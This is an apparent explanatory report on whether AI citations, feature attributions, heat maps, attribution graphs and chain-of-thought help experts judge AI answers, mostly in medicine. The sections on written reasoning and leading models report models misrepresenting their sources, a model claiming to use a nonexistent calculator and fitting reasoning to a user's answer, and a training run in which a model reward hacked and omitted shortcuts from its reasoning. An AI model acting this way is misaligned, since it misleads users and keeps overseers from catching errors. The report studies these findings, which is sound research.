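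When the researchers covered the marked location, GPT-6.1 Sol still gave 94% of its correct answers. When they covered every copy of the fact they found, it gave only 53%. So for about 41% of its correct answers, the model needed the fact from the document, but covering only the marked location would have suggested that it didn't. This share was 46% to 56% for the other three models. These results come from only 25 to 32 questions per model.

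Covering every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact being in the document, but not which copy the model used. ContextCite has the same limitation, and in these tests it split the credit among the copies.

Abbas and colleagues found that ContextCite also struggles to tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Given one claim of each kind, it would pick the one from memory about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A method that compared the model's probability for the disputed value with and without the passages averaged 79% across the six models, but more than half of the claims it flagged would have been false alarms.

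The underlying problem is that a model can take a fact from a passage even when it could produce that fact from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of those. When memory and document agree, as they usually do, both may contribute to the answer, and it may have no single source.

### What triggers a citation

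van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B to see what makes it add a citation. They ran the same question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied some of the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes, from one run into the other. This technique, called activation patching, shows which parts of the network affect the outcome.

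The outcome here was whether the model preferred to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. They scored each patch as follows:

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the bracket. If this value is +4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and +1 after the patch, the score is 3/6, so the patch restored half of the difference.

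Many parts of the network contributed to the behavior. Disrupting a single component could remove more than 60% of it, but no single component could restore most of it. One important step was matching names, in which the model appeared to mark "Uganda" in the question, early in its processing, as a word that also occurred in the document. Although the question was identical in both runs, changing only the activation at that word could switch the citation on or off.

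If other models work similarly, they might cite a passage for a claim it doesn't support just because the passage names the right drug. The mistakes in the planting experiments fit this pattern, though those experiments used a different model.

Van Dort and Heuss then adjusted the components they had found. Strengthening them by 20% produced more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with little effect on its answers. Weakening a similar set by 40% removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations.

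The same adjustment helped far less with questions that required several documents. Strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. At a slightly stronger setting, 124 of 6,808 answers were both correct and correctly cited, up from four. Making a model more likely to cite evidently does little to help it choose the right sources.

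The citations changed while the answers mostly didn't, which suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. But the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two overlap. They also studied only one small model.

### Evidence from leading models

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and mostly general knowledge questions. The rise in answers from memory among the Qwen models might continue in larger ones, but it isn't safe to assume the same of the best commercial systems. Larger models store more facts, so they can answer more questions from memory, but they may also be better at following documents.

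*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 leading models would report that something in the prompt had changed their answer. The prompts contained a user's suggested answer, not a document. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion in the prompt but at most once in four attempts without it.

Nine of the 11 models credited an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 71% and 65%. These results are a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it used, though they are not citation error rates, because models may not treat documents the way they treat a user's suggestions.

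Training can improve a model's account of whether supplied information changed its answer. Zhou's team trained four small open models on examples that stated this correctly. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, did no better than guessing at whether a user's suggestion had influenced its answer. Afterwards, it credited 86% of the suggestions that had influenced it and wrongly credited 14% of those that had not. Training also helped with retrieved passages. The search models, by contrast, were rewarded for correct answers during training, and their citations became no more faithful.

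A model's account of its source can have some connection to how it produced the answer. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 32 billion weights whether an answer had come from a document or from their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed what it said about the source. Copying in its stored activations from a run with a different document always did, even though the wording of the question and answer stayed the same. The models were therefore drawing on traces of the earlier computation. But those traces might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it.

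*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) reports the closest test of leading models with documents. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were given ten scientific papers for each of 47 questions. On average, 90% of the papers GPT-5.5 cited and all of those Claude cited were on the organizers' list of relevant papers. Yet a language model used as a judge rated only 42% of GPT-5.5's claims and 53% of Claude's as supported by the cited papers.

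Michaels and Johnson conclude that the models answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, but their test measured whether the cited papers supported the claims, not whether the models used the papers. A model could use a paper but misread it and make an unsupported claim, or it could answer from memory and make a claim that the paper supports.

### When support is enough

An expert who only wants to know whether a claim is true may not care where the model got it. A pharmacist who reads "Halve the dose in kidney disease" on the current drug label has good evidence for halving the dose, even if the model never used the label.

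Using the cited source faithfully would not make the claim any more reliable. The model that dated the iPhone to 1967 used its source faithfully. In a hospital, a faithful system would repeat a misprinted dose from the guideline, while one that answered from memory might give the right dose.

Wallat and colleagues reply that checking whether a source supports a claim is not always easy. In law and medicine the documents can be long and technical, and a reader who can't fully verify a claim may want to know that the model at least worked from the source. This is a fair point, but knowing that offers limited reassurance, because a model can use a document and still misunderstand it.

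One-sided evidence is a stronger concern. A model that picks a passage because it agrees with the model's answer may leave out retrieved trials that disagree. The pharmacist can catch this by reading everything the system retrieved, and doesn't need to know how the model works to do so.

### When the next case matters

Faithfulness matters when experts use past citations to predict what a system will do next. Suppose the pharmacist checks 50 answers about a drug, and each gives the dose as 10 mg and correctly cites the hospital guideline. She concludes that the system follows the guideline and stops opening the links.

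The hospital then lowers the dose in its guideline from 10 mg to 5 mg. A system that reads the guideline will change its answer, but one that relies on memory may keep recommending 10 mg and cite the new guideline. She could not have learned which kind of system she had from the 50 earlier answers, because the guideline and the model's memory matched every time.

Abbas's experiment is a version of this with dates. If a system ignored changes as often as Qwen2.5-7B did, about five to eight of every 100 answers affected by a new rule would be out of date. The pharmacist could catch each one by opening the link, because the citation would no longer be correct. But after a long run of correct citations, she may have stopped checking.

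The same reasoning applies wherever local rules differ from common practice, such as when a state sets its own filing deadline or an airline sets its own maintenance interval. A model's general knowledge is most likely to be wrong in these cases, and users most need the model to follow the document.

### Who can run the tests

A hospital that controls its own document collection could test for this without looking inside the model. It could make a test copy of the guidelines, change some of the doses, and see whether the answers change too. The research suggests that the false doses should be plausible, and that the hospital should change every copy of a dose, including any in titles, tables and summaries. The test would give an error rate for the system, which the pharmacist needs in order to decide how often to check.

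Someone using a commercial product may have no way to alter its documents. ContextCite and the best detector in Abbas's comparison also need the model's probabilities for particular words. Abbas and colleagues note that leading closed models do not provide the probabilities their method requires.

Van Dort and Heuss go further, arguing that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model, because the same text can come from a document or from memory. They are right that the text of a single answer can't show which of the two it came from. But changing the documents and asking again can show whether the system generally follows them, which is enough to predict what it will do when a guideline changes.

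Access to the model's internals would matter more to an investigator who needs to know which of two agreeing documents led to a particular decision. But activation patching has so far identified parts of one model that affect whether it cites, and has not produced a test that can certify an individual citation as faithful.

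## What can an explanation of the model's internals tell an expert?

Explanations of a model's internals are most useful for showing an expert that an output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a risk score that depends on the number of infusion pumps at the bedside. They are weaker evidence that an output is right, because a model can rely on sensible inputs and still be wrong. Some explanations also misrepresent the model. Certain image heat maps hardly change when the model loses much of what it has learned, and a language model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Researchers can trace some of a language model's computation, but this requires specialists and often fails.

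### Shapley values for a two-input score

A chart of Shapley values usually has one bar for each input. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, judged such charts for a model that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed to be in hospital. Inputs with positive bars pushed the prediction toward "Hospital", and those with negative bars pushed it toward "Home". The doctors preferred these charts to two other kinds of explanation, much as the German heart specialists did.

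An invented risk score with only two inputs shows where the bars come from:

| Lactate | Blood pressure | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10% |
| High | Normal | 20% |
| Normal | Low | 30% |
| High | Low | 60% |

A patient with high lactate and low blood pressure scores 60%, which is 50 points more than a patient with normal values. An explanation has to divide those 50 points between the two inputs, but each input's effect depends on the other. Changing lactate first adds 10 points, and then changing blood pressure adds 40. Changing blood pressure first adds 20 points, and then changing lactate adds 30.

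The *Shapley value* of an input is its average contribution over all the possible orders. Lactate gets (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 points, and blood pressure gets (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 points. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, and n is the number of inputs.
- S is a group of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sum covers every possible group, including the empty one.
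- v(S) is the model's score when it gets the patient's own values for the inputs in S and the comparison patient's values for the rest.
- The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs it is always 1/2. (The exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1.)

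The Pavia model's 23 inputs can form more than 8 million groups, so software uses mathematical shortcuts or estimates the values from a sample.

### What the bars leave out

The result depends on the comparison patient. Suppose the software compares the same patient with someone who has low blood pressure and normal lactate, and who scores 30%. Lactate now gets all 30 points of the difference and blood pressure gets none. Both charts are correct, but the first explains why this patient is at more risk than a healthy person, and the second why she is at more risk than other people with low blood pressure. A doctor who doesn't know which comparison the software made could conclude that blood pressure is unimportant.

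Swapping in values from other patients can also create combinations that never occur, such as three running pumps and no drugs. A model's response to an input unlike anything in its training may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 technical report from Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to be easier to explain, criticizes attribution methods for this problem. The report also cites earlier research showing that two equally accurate models can give contradictory attributions for the same input. A hospital that replaced its model could therefore see the charts change even if the new model was just as accurate.

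The most serious misreading, as with the infusion pumps, is to treat a contribution to the score as a cause of the illness. A drug that only cleared lactate from the blood would lower the hypothetical score from 60% to 30% but leave the patient just as ill.

The Pavia model is even less directly tied to illness, because its training data recorded whether doctors had admitted each patient. If dementia, one of its inputs, pushed a prediction toward "Hospital", the chart would look the same whether patients with dementia had become sicker or doctors had admitted them because nobody could look after them at home.

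A faithful chart can also accompany a wrong prediction. Bergomi and colleagues chose 50 cases so that the model's predictions were wrong in half of them. They found that the Shapley charts agreed with the predictions in all 50, so a doctor could find the errors only by noticing that a reason made no medical sense or that something important was missing.

Many developers do not provide even this much. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of devices that read or stimulate the nervous system, and only 14 of the studies used an explanation method. Twelve of those scored the inputs in some way. Some of the scores were for the researchers' own use, such as deciding which inputs to keep in a model that predicted tinnitus severity.

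### How gradients produce a heat map

The simplest image heat maps, or saliency maps, use gradients. For each pixel, the software calculates how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the pixel's gradient is 0.2. The software then colors the pixels with the largest gradients.

Maps made this way tend to be speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, a popular method, produces smoother ones by using the network's last *convolutional layer*. This layer divides the image into a coarse grid and records how strongly various visual patterns appear in each square. Grad-CAM uses gradients to give each pattern a weight. Suppose one square has a strength of 4 for "dark edge", which has a weight of 0.5, and a strength of 2 for "rib", which has a weight of −0.1. The square's value is 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.8, so it lights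 up. Squares with negative totals stay blank.

These smooth maps lack fine detail. In one common design, the grid is 7 by 7, so each square covers about 2% of the image. A small lung nodule could be much smaller than the patch of color over it.

Gradients have another weakness, which Guide Labs' report also describes. They measure the effect of a tiny change, but a radiologist wants to know what the model would have concluded without the shadow on the lung. Suppose the model's score rises as the shadow gets darker, then levels off. Past that point, making the shadow slightly lighter or darker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and the shadow looks irrelevant, even though erasing it would cut the score to almost nothing.

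### Testing the maps with random weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output, and redrew the maps. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal.

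When the model's upper layers were randomized, maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without identifying them. On a chest X-ray, a map like that would trace the ribs and the heart. A radiologist might find it convincing because it follows the anatomy, even though a badly broken model would produce a similar map.

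Nishanth Arun and colleagues ran a similar test on chest X-rays in 2021, using eight heat map methods. Five of the eight failed on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia. The team also measured how well the maps located the abnormality and whether similar models gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one test.

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings in chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best at marking the right place, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities with small or complicated shapes.

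When a map misses the abnormality, though, a radiologist can't tell why from the map alone. The model may have relied on another part of the image, or it may have relied on the abnormality and the method failed to show this.

Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image influenced the model's output. Suppose a model has learned to recognize collapsed lungs partly from chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat them. If the map highlights a drain on the left while the lung has collapsed on the right, a radiologist will see the problem immediately. But the drain is usually on the same side as the collapse, so one patch of color may cover both, and the radiologist then can't tell which of them the model used.

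### Finding ideas inside a language model

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from a list of active units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for more meaningful parts inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable idea, which the researchers identify by reading the passages that activate the feature.

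An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how the active features lead from a prompt to a particular word. Each point is a feature, and each line shows how much one feature strengthens or weakens another. The full graph is too complicated to read, so software removes the weaker connections and researchers group related features by hand.

When the prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Those combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

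The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to check it against the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it used an intermediate step about the state.

### A diagnosis in an attribution graph

One of the team's prompts described a woman 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The team asked the model which one other symptom to check for, and its answer was visual disturbances.

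Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure, were active even though the prompt did not mention the condition. The pregnancy features did the most to activate them, followed by the blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

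An obstetrician would learn from this graph that a suspected diagnosis led to the question, which facts about the patient mattered most, and that the model also represented an alternative diagnosis. But the model wrote in its next sentence that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, so she could have learned the main point from that.

A graph may be more useful when the written explanation is tidier than the computation. Another prompt described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave a confident list of reasons. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness activated features for heart failure, as a cardiologist would expect. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active, but the man's symptoms contributed little to them. The researchers could not tell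 whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other. A cardiologist could still judge whether chest pain was worth asking about.

The study also traced why the model, when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The model has features, active by default, that make it more likely to say it can't answer. Features for familiar names switch these off. Karpathy's name appeared to be familiar enough to do this, even though the model could not answer correctly.

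This finding could help a developer reduce such mistakes. To check a single citation, an expert user can more easily look up the paper and read its author list.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. The imitation of the model used to build the graphs also has gaps, which appear in the graphs as points nobody can interpret.

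The method did not explain *attention*, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. So the graphs could show that information about a patient's blood pressure had reached a later word, but not why attention had moved it there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added attention to the graphs four months later.

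Time is another obstacle. A trained person may spot the key steps in a successful graph within ten minutes, but usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, and checking it on the original model can take longer. Few doctors could spend that long on one answer. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the preeclampsia example is no reason to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

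The researchers read and labeled the graphs themselves. Their examples show what a trained specialist can find in a model, but not whether a doctor with the same graph would catch a wrong diagnosis. A fair test would give doctors a mix of correct and incorrect answers and compare how many errors they found with and without graphs.

### A model built to be traced

Guide Labs instead changed how the model is built. Its February 2026 announcement, *Steerling-8B*, presents a language model with 8 billion weights as the first that can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts people can understand, and to its training data. The technical report followed in June.

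Steerling-8B has an extra layer just before the step that chooses each word. This layer breaks the network's internal state into a sum of concepts, so the score for any possible word splits exactly into three parts:

word score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for the word "halve" in a sentence about a drug dose is 4.0. The concept "kidney disease" might contribute 1.5 and "drug dosing" 0.7. Unlabeled concepts that the model formed in training might add 1.3, and the remainder might be 0.5. The pharmacist would have names for 2.2 of the 4.0 points, or 55%.

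Before the technical report came out, a commenter in a forum thread also titled *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The report largely answers this objection for the final step, where the concepts are part of the calculation and removing one changes the word scores by a known amount.

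A concept's label may still be incomplete. The report gives the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The numbers would correctly show how much the concept mattered, but the label would mislead readers. The layer also comes after nearly all of the network's computation, so it can show that "kidney disease" favored the word "halve", but not how the network got from the patient's test results to "kidney disease". Guide Labs does not claim to have made the whole model understandable.

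The labels came from software that used language models to tag millions of documents and then merged the tags into about 33,700 concepts, roughly 8% of them medical. Guide Labs tested some of the concepts by showing human annotators lists of words associated with each one. The annotators found a recognizable idea in 55% of their ratings, a borderline one in 27% and an incoherent one in 17%. In separate ratings of how well labels fitted 34 of the concepts, the software's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and labels written by people averaged 3.50. These results suggest that many of the labels make sense, but they don't show whether the labels help an expert find a mistake, which is a much harder test.

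One example in the report suggests that explanations of a model's internals might not help an expert much. A user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model advises against it. The leading concepts behind part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". A financial adviser would learn from these what the passage was about, which was already obvious. The same concepts could easily be behind bad advice about risk.

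The tracing to training data is also weaker than the announcement suggests. The model retrieves training passages that resemble its output, but the technical report states that this retrieval does not estimate whether the passages influenced the output. As with OLMoTrace's word-for-word matches, an expert gets a list of similar texts but no evidence that the model learned the point from them.

Steerling-8B improves on one weakness of ordinary feature attribution. Its training involved filling in hidden words, so the software can measure a word's influence by comparing it with a blank that appeared many times in training. This avoids the strange inputs that other methods create. The loss in ability was modest, with average benchmark performance within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

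### Why written reasoning can mislead

A language model's chain of thought often reads like a careful colleague's notes. Writing out the steps can help the model, because each new word depends on the words before it. But producing each word also takes a great deal of computation that is never written down, and ordinary training does not force the written steps to match that computation.

Lindsey and colleagues compared written reasoning that matched the model's computation with written reasoning that did not. In one case, the graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku found the square root of 0.64 by taking the square root of 64, and its written steps were a fair account of this. In another, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the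 graph, but the graph was incomplete.

In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backward, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.76, so a reader could take 0.8 as a rounded figure. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model produced reasoning that led to those instead.

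If a doctor writes "I think this is pneumonia, what do you think?", a model could likewise list findings chosen to fit her guess. The arithmetic example was artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find. But in the tests of 11 leading models described earlier, most models also rarely acknowledged when a user's suggestion had changed their answer.

Training can widen the gap between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which concern *reward hacking*. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, it might write a program that recognizes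 the test questions and returns the expected answers.

Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning taught the model to leave the shortcuts out of it.

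At the end of the run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning can reveal a problem. Reasoning that shows no problem is weaker evidence that none exists. The percentages come from training tasks and do not measure how often a model omits something when it gives medical or legal advice.

An expert can still check whether the written reasoning supports the answer, just as she can with a cited source. But this check won't show whether the model agreed with her diagnosis only because she had mentioned it first. To look for that, she could ask again in a new conversation without mentioning her diagnosis and see whether the answer changes.

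## Which explanations lead experts to better decisions?

Explanations tend to make people follow an AI's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. In experiments with experts, marking the part of a scan that a prediction was based on sometimes improved their accuracy, but heat maps did little to keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. In an experiment with non-experts, people were misled by wrong answers less often when they saw source passages than when they saw explanations written by a language model.

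Two experiments with physicians compared explanations that marked regions of an image with explanations that showed similar images. This is close to comparing the workings of a model with its sources and data. Neither experiment tested dated records or source documents, which an expert could check more directly.

### Can the expert check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. In one of its examples, an AI says that a maze has a way through. A person can either take its word or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall, without needing to know how the AI found it.

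The check can confirm an answer but not refute it, because a bad path does not prove that the maze has no good one. The explanation also has to fit the question. Fok and Weld predict that a path to one exit would not help someone decide which of three exits is nearest, but that the shortest paths to all three would.

Highlighted text can be useful for one task and useless for another. If a reader wants to know where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm answers the question. But suppose an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines. Even if the highlighting shows exactly what the AI relied on, the reader has to read the rest of the review to learn that the critic hated the film.

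Feature attributions have this problem too. An AI can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a correct one, so a doctor who spots a bad reason still has to make the diagnosis herself. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations of a model's workings can help developers and auditors, but they doubt that these explanations help much with a single decision.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from earlier studies. They looked for *complementary performance*, which means a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five results in which the explanation allowed checking showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and in the remaining three, people also achieved it without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results were known. Only one of the 29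 tasks, sepsis treatment, was medical.

Showing experts where an AI output came from may help most when the output is a factual claim, such as a drug dose. When the output is a forecast, such as whether a patient will collapse, tracing the data to its source lets a doctor verify the inputs but not the forecast itself.

### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations could keep a faulty model from misleading clinicians. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

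Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

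The heat maps may have helped slightly with the biased model, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The maps did show the bias. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older, and its maps highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, instead of anything in the lungs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one such X-ray. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

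An explanation of the model's internals should catch mistakes like this one and the alarm that relied on infusion pumps. A clinician who understood the map could have ignored the prediction and relied on her own judgment, which would have recovered most of the 11 points lost. Jabbour suggested that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate, so training might help, but this experiment did not test that.

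### Marked regions on scans

Marking the important part of an image worked better in a trial with brain scans. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Everyone read the scans three times in separate sessions: without AI, with only an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

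The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, and they improved accuracy most on difficult scans that did show bleeding. Rejecting correct advice did more damage overall than accepting wrong advice, perhaps partly because there was more correct advice to reject. The AI was right in 80% of cases, according to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), a report on the trial's publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*. That is 40 of the 50 scans, so a reader who rejected one in ten correct predictions would make four mistakes, while one who accepted three in ten wrong predictions would make three.

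Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84, compared with reading without AI. For a reader who is right 80% of the time alone, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. The figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotations, so it does not show how much the annotations added.

Other experiments compared predictions with and without explanations:

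- *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* describes radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.
- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans.
- Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant.

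| Participants | Accuracy with prediction only | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Neurosurgeons, brain scans | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Breast cancer clinicians, breast images | 73.6% | 66.3% |

The chest radiologists' improvement was statistically significant. Both groups detected about 90% of the disease, so the gain seems to have come from fewer false alarms. The neurosurgeons' improvement was small enough to be due to chance, although the prediction alone had raised their accuracy from 82.5%.

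The breast cancer clinicians did worse when the AI also showed its estimate of the tumor's location. But they all went through the conditions in the same order, from the simplest display to the most detailed, so tiredness or differences between the sets of images could have contributed. Rezaeian and colleagues also did not report results separately for right and wrong predictions, so it is unclear whether the clinicians rejected more good advice or accepted more bad advice.

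In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explained predictions than with predictions alone, and those with more experience benefited about as much as the rest.

Fok and Weld's idea may explain some of these differences. An annotation on a brain scan shows a radiologist where to look, so she can see for herself whether there is blood. Like the line through the maze, it helps her check the answer, even if it reveals little about how the model reached its prediction. A heat map over a patient's bones does not give her a similarly quick way to reach the right diagnosis. Annotations also cannot help her find a bleed that the AI missed, because the AI would not have marked it.

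### Similar images or marked regions?

Between April and September 2022, 220 US physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The physicians included 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition and a note that the AI had matched the patient's image to this example from its training data.

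| Explanation | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Marked regions | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar training image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped more when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the difference between the groups was too small to distinguish from chance, and both missed about three-quarters of the diagnoses. Physicians spent less time considering advice that came with boxes, and the researchers concluded that physicians were more inclined to accept this advice without checking it.

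Radiologists drew the boxes and picked the matching images to imitate an AI, so the study compared two displays rather than real internals and real provenance. No group worked without explanations, so either display might have been worse than a plain prediction.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did include such a group, and they used a real model. They asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs, with one of four displays:

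- a prediction and the model's confidence in it
- the same with a heat map
- the same with similar images that shared the predicted diagnosis
- the same with an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyze images

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI raised that to 33%, averaged across the displays. Physicians who saw only the prediction improved the most and those with the written explanation improved the least, but the difference of about 8 points was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that explanations made physicians less accurate. Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, which is true of the averages.

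Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that expertise protected them. It may have, but physicians who get only about one case in nine right can't become much less accurate. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, so the more obvious problem is how much of its correct advice the physicians did not use.

The one benefit of the written explanations was that physicians who read them were better at judging how likely they themselves were to be right, which could help them decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

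The software showed only similar images that had the diagnosis the model predicted, so a wrong prediction came with several examples that seemed to support it. Physicians would have a better chance of noticing a mistake if the display also included similar-looking images of other diseases. The images are also weak as provenance, because resemblance doesn't show that they influenced the model.

### Experts and lay people

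Xu's team ran a similar experiment with 623 members of the public, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

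Every explanation made people gain more from the AI's right predictions and lose more from its wrong ones. Written explanations increased both gains and losses the most, but still had the best overall result. The AI was right about ten of each person's 12 images, so the gains counted five times as much as the losses.

The lay people and the physicians had different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. For a fairer comparison, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

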